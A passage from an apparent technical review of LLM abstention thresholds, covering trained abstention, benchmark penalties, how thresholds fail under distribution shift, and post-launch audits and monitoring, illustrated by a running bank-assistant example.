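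In one study, researchers trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each penalty and tested the copies on competition mathematics. The copy trained with no penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, the model got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34.4%. Training can fail when the penalty is very high. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

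A deployer with several error costs would need several of these models. A single model that reads the penalty from its prompt would be more convenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues trained one, drawing the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. It abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. The researchers suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

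Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out one way the signal can disappear. Their reward is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which gives the same cutoff as Kalai and colleagues' rule. Training samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If the model attempts an answer every time, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.20. The differences between rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing from the change. Only a group of responses with at least one abstention provides direct information about t.

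Moon used supervised examples to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model when to answer at each target. After training on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a target it had not seen in training, though it should have answered more questions at the lower target. Training on four targets largely corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

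Neither version was robust to wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt at t = 0.75, the first model went from answering 1% of questions to more than 93%, and the second also answered 93%. A deployer who relies on trained abstention has to recheck it after every change to the prompt, including changes that have nothing to do with confidence. An external threshold also needs rechecking, because a new prompt can change the answers and their scores, but the system applies the threshold regardless of the prompt's wording.

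### Trained abstention at matched coverage

Models trained to abstain often make fewer errors than the same model with an external threshold. That doesn't establish that they are better at choosing when to abstain, because training also changes the answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage q. If μ is the original model's base error rate, the selective risk is

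μ/q − G − D × (1 − q)/q.

G is the net number of errors that training corrected, as a share of the answers shown. D is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. In the running example at 85% coverage, μ is 13.5%, G is 0 because the drafts are unchanged, and D is 790/1,500, or 53%. The risk is therefore 6.6%, as before. If training corrected a net 200 errors among the answers shown and left D unchanged, the risk would fall to 4.2%, although the system would be no better at abstaining.

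Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL looked much better at abstaining than an external threshold on the model's token probabilities (D was 84.3% compared with 59.5%), but no better than a threshold on semantic entropy (84.6%). G still averaged 5.1 percentage points, so TruthRL's lower risk came from better answers.

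A developer can get better answers without training the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models for accuracy alone, then fitted a probe to their activations and applied a threshold to its score. At matched coverage, the average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other abstention-training methods. The margin over TruthRL is narrow, and the probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the operator can also change the probe's threshold after training, which is an advantage even where the risks are equal.

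Terven and colleagues got a similar result with one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested it on 2,000 trivia questions at targets of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in training. The table shows coverage and score averaged over the two targets. Always abstaining again scores 0.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
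| Best of four versions trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| External threshold on calibrated self-verification | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| External threshold on a trained detector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The trained detector showed more answers than the best abstention-trained model and made fewer errors among them, so matching their coverage exactly would not change the order. However, the abstention training was brief, with only 504 questions, and its results varied a lot between runs. On a second set of questions, every method in the table, including the trained detector, scored below 0.

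Mohamadi and colleagues report contrary evidence. On the mathematics problems, their separately trained models scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied to that confidence, especially at high penalties. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they don't separate the effect of better answers from that of better abstention, and an external threshold could use scores other than stated confidence. Still, a deployer with a single, stable and very high penalty for errors has some reason to try a model trained for that penalty.

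The separately trained models can also be used in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each problem first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, then to progressively less cautious ones until one answered. Stopping at the model trained with a penalty of 1 gave 88.5% correct answers and 6.9% wrong ones, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. Adding the model trained with no penalty raised correct answers by 1.5 percentage points, to 90.0%, and wrong ones by 3.1 points, to 10.0%.

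### The threshold inside a benchmark's score

Any benchmark that scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions implies a confidence target t, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Plain accuracy implies t = 0, since a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which implies t = 0.5.

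The next table scores the running example under three penalties, in points per 100 questions. It also gives the "hallucination rate" that AA-Omniscience reports, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions.

| Bands answered | Selective risk | "Hallucination rate" | Penalty 0 (accuracy) | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.0% | 49.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
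| A–B | 3.7% | 8.0% | 67.4 | 64.8 | 44.0 |
| A–C | 6.6% | 27.2% | 79.4 | 73.8 | 29.0 |
| A–D | 10.5% | 66.7% | 85.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| A–E | 13.5% | 100% | 86.5 | 73.0 | −35.0 |

Accuracy is highest when the system answers everything. Under AA-Omniscience's penalty, withholding only band E scores best. But for a deployer who considers an error ten times as bad as an abstention (a penalty of 9), withholding only band E is worse than never answering. The ranking of models can also change with the penalty, so a deployer for whom errors are more harmful should use a suitable penalty to rescore the published counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

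The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly and never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its few failures are all wrong answers. A model that gets 10% right, gets 45% wrong and abstains on the other 45% has a rate of 50%, although 82% of the answers it gives are wrong. A deployer with a risk cap needs the selective risk, which follows from the accuracy a (correct answers as a share of all questions) and the hallucination rate h:

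selective risk = h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a)).

The denominator is the coverage. In the table's third row, a = 79.4% and h = 27.2%, so coverage is 85% and selective risk is 6.6%.

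## Whether thresholds tuned on benchmarks hold on real traffic

A threshold can be relied on only for queries like the ones used to choose it. If a bank tunes τ on public trivia questions and then opens its assistant to customers, the topics, the wording and the share of questions the model gets wrong will all change. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Some shifts leave the best threshold unchanged, some move it, and some leave no useful threshold.

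### What a shift does to the running example

If an error is ten times as bad for the bank as an abstention, the cutoff is a 10% chance of error, and the system shows answers in bands A and B.

Customers may start asking harder questions while the error rate at each score stays the same. Suppose band A shrinks from 5,000 drafts to 3,000, band B stays at 2,000, bands C and D grow to 2,000 each, and band E grows to 1,000. Drafts are still wrong 8% of the time in band B and 20% in band C, so the cost-based threshold is still correct. But coverage falls from 70% to 50%. Selective risk rises from 3.7% to 4.4% because band A, the safest, makes up a smaller share of the drafts users see.

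Thresholds chosen in other ways fare worse under the same change. If the bank capped selective risk at 5%, it could show bands A and B plus two fifths of band C, which would meet the cap exactly. After the change, the same rule gives a selective risk of 6.6%. If the bank had instead set the threshold so that staff received 1,500 drafts, they would now receive 3,000.

Errors can also become more common while the detector scores right answers and wrong answers just as before. Suppose the base error rate μ doubles to 27%. Band B held 160 of the 1,350 wrong answers, so it now holds 320 of 2,700. It held 1,840 of the 8,650 correct answers, so it now holds about 1,553 of 7,300. Its error rate is therefore 320/1,873, or 17%, which is past the cutoff, and the bank should show only band A. In general, the change multiplies the odds of error at every score by

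k = [μ′/(1 − μ′)] / [μ/(1 − μ)],

where μ′ is the new base error rate. Here k is 2.37. With a continuous score that was calibrated before the change, the bank would have to lower τ from 0.10 to about 0.045. AUROC stays the same, so a deployer who checks only AUROC would miss the problem.

In the worst case, the detector no longer ranks drafts by how likely they are to be wrong, and every band has the same 13.5% error rate. Moving the threshold then changes how many drafts the system shows but not how often they are wrong. Because 13.5% is above the cutoff, the best policy is to show no drafts.

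| What changed | Coverage, old threshold | Selective risk, old threshold | Cost, old threshold | Best policy now | Cost, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 3.7% | 5,600 | A–B | 5,600 |
| Harder mix | 50% | 4.4% | 7,200 | A–B | 7,200 |
| Errors twice as common | 62% | 8.4% | 8,990 | A | 7,660 |
| Ranking lost | 70% | 13.5% | 12,450 | None | 10,000 |

Someone has to grade answers to tell which change has happened, because the scores can be the same in both cases. When errors double, coverage falls to 62% and selective risk is 8.4%. A harder mix could produce exactly the same band sizes, and so the same coverage, but selective risk would be 3.8%.

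### A different mix of questions

Salem and colleagues measured how a harder mix of questions affects a capped error rate, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and science questions from ARC-Challenge. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, using the model's own error score in one version of the test and a different model's score in the other. They then chose a threshold to cap selective risk at 10% on an equal mix and tested it on a mix that was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. The table shows how often selective risk exceeded the cap over 500 random splits of the data.

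| Model | One threshold, no shift | One threshold, own score | Separate thresholds, own score | One threshold, other model's score | Separate thresholds, other model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Sorting questions by the model's own score reproduces the harder mix from the running example, since the error rate at each score stays the same. Sorting by another model's score can change that error rate as well as the mix, because the first model's answers to questions that are hard for the other model are more likely to be wrong than its own scores suggest.

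Even without a shift, the single threshold failed in 9% to 11% of splits, about twice the 5% that the method is meant to allow. This is probably because the researchers tested 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, and because the test sets were noisy. For Qwen3-4B, the effect of the shift is therefore the rise from 11% to 47%, rather than from 5%. Most of these failures were fairly small, as the model's average selective risk after the shift was 9.9%.

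Separate thresholds for each group largely prevented the failures. If every group's error rate is within a cap, the average is too, whatever the mix of groups. In the earlier example, the bank's average error rate would rise from 5% to 8% if business customers' share of the shown answers doubled. If separate thresholds held each group to 5%, the average would stay at or below 5%.

This protection reduces coverage, because one group's low error rate can no longer make up for another's high one. In the running example, a system with a single threshold and a 10% cap can show 93.5% of drafts, including most of band D, where 44% are wrong. If each band had to meet the cap separately, the system could show only bands A and B, or 70% of drafts. A cost-based cutoff of 10% leads to the same policy. Both rules depend on the error rate of similar drafts rather than the average over everything shown,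 so they still hold when the mix of drafts changes.

Salem and colleagues measured the loss of coverage for a more elaborate version of the method, without a shift. This version compares each draft with the threshold for its difficulty group. It then compares the drafts that fail with a broader threshold, calibrated on drafts that the group thresholds rejected. It also divides the failure probability among all the thresholds so that the guarantee covers every group at once. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma.

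For Qwen3-4B, dividing the failure probability accounted for about 11 of the 37 points lost. Calibrating the broader thresholds on leftover drafts, which are harder than average, accounted for most of the rest. Selective risk fell to 1.8%, so the deployer would have given up those points for much more safety than the 10% cap required.

Separate thresholds also require that the system can identify which group a query belongs to when it arrives. That is easy for business customers who have logged in, but a bank that wants a threshold for each topic must first classify the question. The thresholds also protect only against changes in the sizes of the groups. If business customers start asking about a new product that the model wasn't trained on, the threshold for that group will be wrong.

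### Moving a threshold to another dataset

A new dataset usually has a different base error rate, sometimes a very different one. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) gave four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. The models were wrong on 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, 74% from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 2.5% from ARC-Challenge.

For each of three benchmarks, Cherif chose the thresholds with the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), then applied them to the other two. The table gives the average F1 over the six detectors. For comparison, the last row gives the F1 of a system that withholds every answer.

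| Threshold tuned on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (withhold everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from the two benchmarks with frequent errors were nearly useless on ARC-Challenge. At an F1 of 0.06, a threshold that caught all five errors there would also have withheld about 155 of the 195 correct answers. The scores of 0.82 and 0.85 are weak evidence of successful transfer because they mainly reflect how common errors were, and withholding every answer would have scored at least as well. Even the threshold tuned on ARC-Challenge reached only 0.19 there, though with just five errors, none of the figures in the ARC-Challenge column is precise.

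The 37-fold spread may partly come from grading. Salem and colleagues' models, all larger than Cherif's, got 13% to 22% of ARC-Challenge wrong, so an error rate of 2.5% is surprisingly low. *Does the Ranking Hold?* recommends checking automated grades against published accuracy in this way before relying on the grades.

Kotte came closer to isolating the effect of more frequent errors. In one test, examples with above-median losses appeared up to three times. This makes errors more common but roughly preserves how the detector scores good and bad outputs. The share of fixed thresholds that exceeded their caps rose from 8% to 56%.

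The order of examples in a dataset can affect whether a threshold holds. Kotte calibrated thresholds on the first 60% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. In one dataset of news articles, the test articles were published later than the calibration articles. Of the 25 thresholds, 15 exceeded their caps.

The failures were much larger in Kotte's 16 transfers between datasets, where each threshold was meant to cap selective risk at 10%. Twelve transfers took name-extraction thresholds from newswire text to social media posts or Wikipedia, and four took question-answering thresholds from trivia questions to Google searches. Selective risk exceeded the cap in 14 transfers, ranging from 19% to 100%. (For names, this is the average loss, since an output can be partly right.) In the other two, the model answered almost nothing.

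On the Google searches, the old thresholds were far too loose but still removed some errors. The four models would have been wrong on 75% to 84% of all the searches but were wrong on 39% to 56% of those they answered, so the detectors evidently kept some ability to rank answers by their likelihood of error. With names, the outputs shown under four of the 12 thresholds had a higher average loss than the dataset as a whole. For the largest model on social media posts, the average loss was 67% on the shown outputs and 40% on the whole dataset. Some of these results may rest on very few shown outputs.

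These transfers were a severe test because the base error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%. Even a perfect detector would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of outputs to meet the cap, and a threshold tuned on the new dataset might have failed too. Kotte's result is good evidence that a guarantee from one dataset means little on a much harder one, but 14 in 16 is not a sensible estimate of the risk for a deployer whose traffic resembles the calibration data.

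A transferred threshold can also be too strict. Salem and colleagues calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and applied the threshold to ARC-Challenge. Llama answered 28.8% of the questions, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma answered none. With a threshold calibrated on ARC-Challenge itself, Llama answered 69.5%. An operator who monitors only errors would miss this failure, because it produces needless abstentions instead of errors.

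The researchers also applied thresholds calibrated on Natural Questions to trivia, the reverse of Kotte's direction, and the models again answered nothing. But the models answered nothing even when the researchers calibrated on 500 trivia questions, so the transfer can't be the only cause.

### When the detector stops ranking answers

Changing the threshold can't help if the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. This can happen when a detector trained on one subject scores answers on another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) examines detectors that read fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers. Earlier work had found that the activity of such neurons predicts errors on general-knowledge questions.

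Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector for each of six subjects: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgment and security flaws in code. They tested every detector on every subject, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects matched and 0.563 when they didn't. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the first AUROC would catch about 43% of errors while flagging 10% of right answers, and one with the second would catch about 15%.

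Detectors transferred better between some subjects than others. Those trained on law reached an AUROC of 0.698 on science, and those trained on science reached 0.722 on law. But with one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, far worse than chance. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons that predict errors in one subject can predict correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that both tasks have only two possible answers, so a detector might learn which of the two the model tends to get wrong, which would not help it detect the model's uncertainty on another task. Some comparisons also used as few as 26 test answers.

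Detectors that need no training can have the same problem. One of Cherif's detectors checks whether the available evidence entails the answer. Its AUROC was 0.62 on TruthfulQA but 0.41 on Natural Questions, which is worse than chance.

Researchers knew of the problem before the current generation of language models. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from an unfamiliar source, such as news articles. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. Mixing sources makes confidence scores worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct, even if the scores rank answers well within each source, because an answer to an unfamiliar question is more likely to be wrong than an answer to a familiar one with the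 same score.

To address this, they trained a small classifier to predict errors from the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest probabilities. The table shows the largest share of questions each method could answer at 80% accuracy.

| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Classifier trained on familiar questions only | 53.7% |
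| Classifier trained on familiar questions and a second source | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The second source was never the one used in the test, so examples of one kind of unfamiliar question helped with another. The gain was modest and well short of what a perfect ranking would allow. These figures also use the threshold that works best on the test data, whereas a deployer has to choose one beforehand and could do worse.

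Some detectors may never have ranked answers as well as their benchmark results suggest. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers, without access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these four.

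The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On one, the best detectors were probes trained on graded examples, which reached about 0.91, while detectors trained without grades were close to chance. On the other, where models answered from retrieved documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That test set had only about 100 answers, too few to rule out that the detectors can rank answers weakly. But a deployer who chose a detector because it scored 0.98 on a flawed benchmark could find that no threshold works.

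### A new prompt or a new model

A threshold can fail even if users keep asking the same questions. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with a standard prompt, then changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal academic wording | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 20.3% | 67.4% |

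Formal wording made little difference, but asking the model for reasoning raised selective risk to twice the 10% cap. Coverage fell at the same time, so an operator without graded answers could have concluded that the system had simply become more conservative. A threshold calibrated on the reasoning prompt lowered selective risk to 6.7%, but coverage was only 36%.

Replacing the model can make the detector less reliable, as well as the threshold. *HALT* (2026) presents a detector that reads the sequence of token probabilities in an answer. Its performance dropped substantially on answers from a model it wasn't trained on, so each model needs its own detector. Training one takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but the deployer also has to collect graded answers from the new model.

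Sometimes the direction of the score changes too. In Cherif's tests of small models, three of the six detectors gave correct answers slightly higher error scores than wrong ones. One of them was semantic entropy, which assumes that a model's answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. Cherif attributes this to the models often repeating the same misconception but expressing correct answers in different ways. Cherif reversed the three scores before calculating the results, but a deployer who took the detector and its threshold from a study of larger models wouldn't know to do that.

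### From benchmarks to live users

All of these experiments moved a threshold or detector from one benchmark or prompt to another, and it isn't clear whether moving to live users is easier or harder. It is easier in some ways, since a bank's traffic usually changes gradually, while the experiments replaced every question at once. But customers leave out details, refer to earlier messages and ask several things together, whereas benchmark questions are complete and usually have one answer that a grader can check. A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, which would make its base error rate lower on the benchmark than on a company's own queries.

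Published tests of error detectors on real conversations are rare. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, describe their benchmark as the first for error detection built entirely from them. They took 400 exchanges from a public log of chats with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023, and graded two answers in each by hand. Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained an error, meaning a false statement, a contradiction or a failure to address the request.

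Six open models then judged each answer. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, caught 64.5% of the faulty answers, and 63.3% of the answers it flagged were faulty, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Gemma-3-27B caught 72.1% of the faulty answers, but only 53.9% of the answers it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that Qwen flagged about 17% of the sound answers and Gemma about 28%.

Results like these are worse than typical benchmark scores partly because of the base error rate. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on a test set in which half the answers were faulty, Qwen's precision would be 79% instead of 63%, and its F1 would be 0.71. Disagreement among graders also limits how high a detector can score. When three people graded the same 200 conversations, the average F1 between pairs of graders was 0.74. A judge with an F1 of 0.64 therefore agreed with the final grades only somewhat less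 than the graders agreed with one another.

The sample is also cleaner than live traffic. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions, removed very short and very long questions, and left out stories and code. The models that wrote the answers are more than three years old, so the 31.4% is a poor guide to current error rates. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict, so the study had no adjustable threshold to carry over from a benchmark.

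Some evidence comes from detectors that screen users' prompts instead of the model's answers. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that thresholds set on curated prompts often caused more false alarms than intended among ordinary users.

Error rates can also vary widely by topic within a single stream of traffic. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 60% of answers were faulty in conversations about mathematics and in those about dates and times, about twice the overall rate. Suppose a detector's scores are calibrated on all the traffic together, and the distribution of scores for right answers is the same in every topic, as is the distribution for wrong answers. By the formula for k, a mathematics answer scored at 0.10 would then have about a 27% chance of being wrong. A bank that set one threshold for its whole assistant could meet its target on average and still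 show far more errors than it intended to customers who ask about interest calculations.

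## Keeping the threshold correct after launch

A deployer can avoid moving a threshold from a benchmark by choosing it on live queries. But queries, models and prompts keep changing, so someone has to grade answers for as long as the system runs. The work has five steps:

1. Run the detector on live queries without acting on its scores.
2. Grade a random sample of drafts, including ones the system would withhold.
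3. Set τ from costs, a risk cap or review capacity.
4. Apply the threshold to a small share of traffic, then to more.
5. Audit random answers, and reset τ when the audits or a known change call for it.

### From trial run to full release

During the trial run, the system logs a score for every draft but doesn't act on it. If the assistant is new, staff answer the customers, and graders can later compare the drafts with the staff's replies. A week or two of scores is enough to show the coverage each threshold would give and how much that coverage varies from day to day.

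A program should pick the drafts to grade at random, and graders should not see the scores. If a bank graded only the drafts it meant to show, it could estimate selective risk, but not how many correct answers it would withhold or whether a looser threshold would be safe. It can grade more drafts near the likely cutoff if it corrects for this afterwards. For example, if it grades half of band C and a tenth of band A, it multiplies the counts by 2 and 10. (The exact confidence bound for a risk cap assumes equal sampling, so it no longer applies to the combined counts.)

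A staged release limits the harm if the estimate of selective risk is wrong. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 queries a week and applies the threshold to 5% of them. It shows about 350 answers, and if selective risk is 3.7%, about 13 of them should be wrong. If graders find 40, the bank can stop the release before most customers are affected.

The early stages also show how people react to abstentions, which a silent trial can't. Some will rephrase a declined question until a draft gets through. Each attempt is another chance for a wrong draft to score below τ, so selective risk could be higher than in the trial.

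### Random audits

After launch, the bank should regularly grade a random sample of the answers it has shown. If the true selective risk is 3.7%, an audit of 500 answers finds 18 or 19 errors on average, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.037 × 0.963 / 500) = 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points. The estimate will usually fall between 2.0% and 5.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

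An audit of this size reliably detects only large failures. If selective risk rose to 8.4%, as it did when errors became twice as common in the running example, the audit would find about 42 errors. It has to find at least 34 to show with 95% confidence that the risk is above a 5% cap, and if the true risk is 6%, that happens only about a quarter of the time. To show that the risk is below the cap, it has to find 16 or fewer, which happens about a third of the time if the true risk is 3.7%. Most single audits of a healthy system therefore can't show whether the risk is above or below the cap, and the bank will have to combine several.

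The bank should also grade some of the drafts it withholds. In the running example, 36% of the drafts in bands C to E are wrong. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the bank would notice if a better model reduced that share to 15%. It could then consider loosening the threshold.

Complaints and clicks cost less than audits but can't replace them, because users miss many errors. Suppose customers click thumbs-down on 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. With bands A and B shown, 2.7% of answers get a thumbs-down. This would rise to 3.3% if twice as many of the shown answers were wrong, but also if errors stayed the same and customers clicked thumbs-down on 2.7% of right answers. Withheld drafts get no clicks, so clicks can't show whether an abstention was a false alarm. Complaints are still worth reading, because one may reveal a rare but serious error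 that a sample of 500 would miss.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every query. Kotte tested a version for abstention. With an error score, its rule is

new τ = old τ + γ × (α − ℓ).

Here ℓ is 1 if the system has just shown a wrong answer, and 0 if it has shown a correct one or abstained. The step size γ sets how fast τ moves. With a cap of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a shown error lowers τ by 0.0095 and any other outcome raises it by 0.0005, so one error offsets the increases from 19 other queries.

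Adding up the updates over T queries shows that the average of ℓ is

α − (final τ − initial τ)/(γT),

provided τ never reaches the end of its allowed range. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average is within one percentage point of α after 10,000 queries, whatever the queries were.

That average can meet the cap while the answers shown breach it, because it counts abstentions as successes. If the system answers 30% of queries and one in six of those answers is wrong, only 5% of all queries end in an error. The average meets the 5% target, but selective risk is nearly 17%. An average can also hide a bad period, since 5,000 queries with a 1% error rate and 5,000 with a 9% error rate average 5%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract caps errors at all times. A burst of errors in the first thousand answers breaches that contract, and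 later good results can't undo the breach.

The rule also can't keep the system abstaining for long. While the system abstains, ℓ is 0, so τ rises until the system starts answering again, even if no threshold is safe.

Adaptive conformal inference worked in Kotte's tests of gradual change. In the test that split datasets by order, it cut violations from 60% of settings to 4%. In the test that repeated difficult examples, it kept them below 12%, compared with up to 56% for fixed thresholds.

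Updating the threshold did not help with abrupt transfers to another dataset. Kotte tried seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. With each, selective risk exceeded the 10% cap in 14 of 16 transfers, as often as with a fixed threshold. The few runs that met the cap abstained on nearly everything. Base error rates on those datasets were so high that a better step size could not have made the system useful.

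The rule works only if every answer the system shows is graded quickly and accurately, which few deployers can manage. It doesn't need grades for withheld drafts, but working without them limits what it can guarantee. Kotte proves that if the distribution can change arbitrarily, no method that uses grades only for shown answers can guarantee staying within the cap at all times and still answer anything. With such a method, the only way to test whether answering is safe is to show answers, and those answers may breach the cap.

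### Alarms for rising risk

A deployer can instead leave τ alone and raise an alarm when the risk passes the cap. Repeating an ordinary test causes too many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a new sample every month, has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with a betting test. It is the reverse of the one Kotte used to certify thresholds, because it bets that the risk is above the cap. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each graded answer by

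1 + λ(z − α),

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The bet size λ may depend only on earlier grades. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1/δ. If the risk never exceeds α, the chance of an alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

With a 5% cap and δ = 5%, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. A bet size of 0.7 multiplies the stake by 1.665 after an error and by 0.965 after a correct answer. If selective risk jumps to 8.4% when monitoring starts, the alarm sounds after about 300 graded answers. If it jumps to 6%, even the best bet size needs about 3,000. A bank that grades one in 20 of the answers it shows would notice the larger breach after about 6,000 shown answers and the smaller one after about 60,000.

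Timans and colleagues assume that the correct label arrives after every query, but the same calculation works if only a random sample of queries is labelled. Their guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so a deployer who watches many thresholds and moves to whichever looks safest needs to correct for the number of tests. They leave updating the model after an alarm to future work.

An alarm can sound sooner if a second model grades extra answers. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine one true label with 15 model-generated labels at each step. They estimate the error rate from the model's labels, then correct it by how far those labels differ from the true ones where both exist. In a question-answering test, harder prompts began at step 200 and the risk passed its limit at step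 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. It sounded at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and a weight that adapted to its reliability.

That is still a long delay, partly because this monitor tracks average risk since launch. If the bank's risk were 3.7% for 10,000 answers and then rose to 8.4%, the average would not pass 5% for another 3,800 answers. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but the deployer would have to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the restarts.

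Other alarms monitor the queries and the model's outputs, so they need no grades. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several in *SHIFT-JEV* on two models that choose from a list of options. One alarm added up how unfamiliar the inputs were. It caught nearly every complete switch to new subjects or new kinds of request, usually within about a dozen queries, but missed almost every change in how often each option was correct. Another alarm compared how often the model had recently chosen each option with how often it usually did. It caught 95% to 99% of those changes, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 10% on the two models.

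These alarms show that something has changed, but not that errors have increased, so the deployer should grade a new sample. Meanwhile, the system can switch to a stricter threshold. Compared with a simpler system that didn't switch, this reduced the share of streams exceeding a 10% cap on general-knowledge questions from 98% to 44% for a small model and from 100% to 84% for a larger one. On one set of customer requests, however, the small model exceeded the cap on more streams with switching (38%, versus 20% without) and answered fewer queries.

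### Learning from users' feedback

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that learns the threshold from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on shown answers. The method gives each candidate threshold a weight and draws one at random for each query, favouring those with higher weights. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to an error or an abstention, with a larger penalty for errors.

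One reaction provides information about many thresholds. If a draft with s = 0.20 gets a thumbs-down, every threshold above 0.20 would have shown the same wrong answer, so the method penalises them all. If the system withholds a draft with s = 0.31, every threshold at or below 0.31 would have withheld it too. With 100 candidate thresholds, using this information makes the bound on the method's excess loss about ten times smaller.

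The method's guarantee applies only over the long run, so early errors can exceed the cap. The method also measures risk from user feedback. If customers click thumbs-down on 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, a 5% cap on thumbs-down permits a true selective risk of 16.7%. In the running example, the bank could then show all 10,000 drafts and still appear to meet its cap. Using expert grades instead of clicks would be safer.

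### Guarantees on changing data

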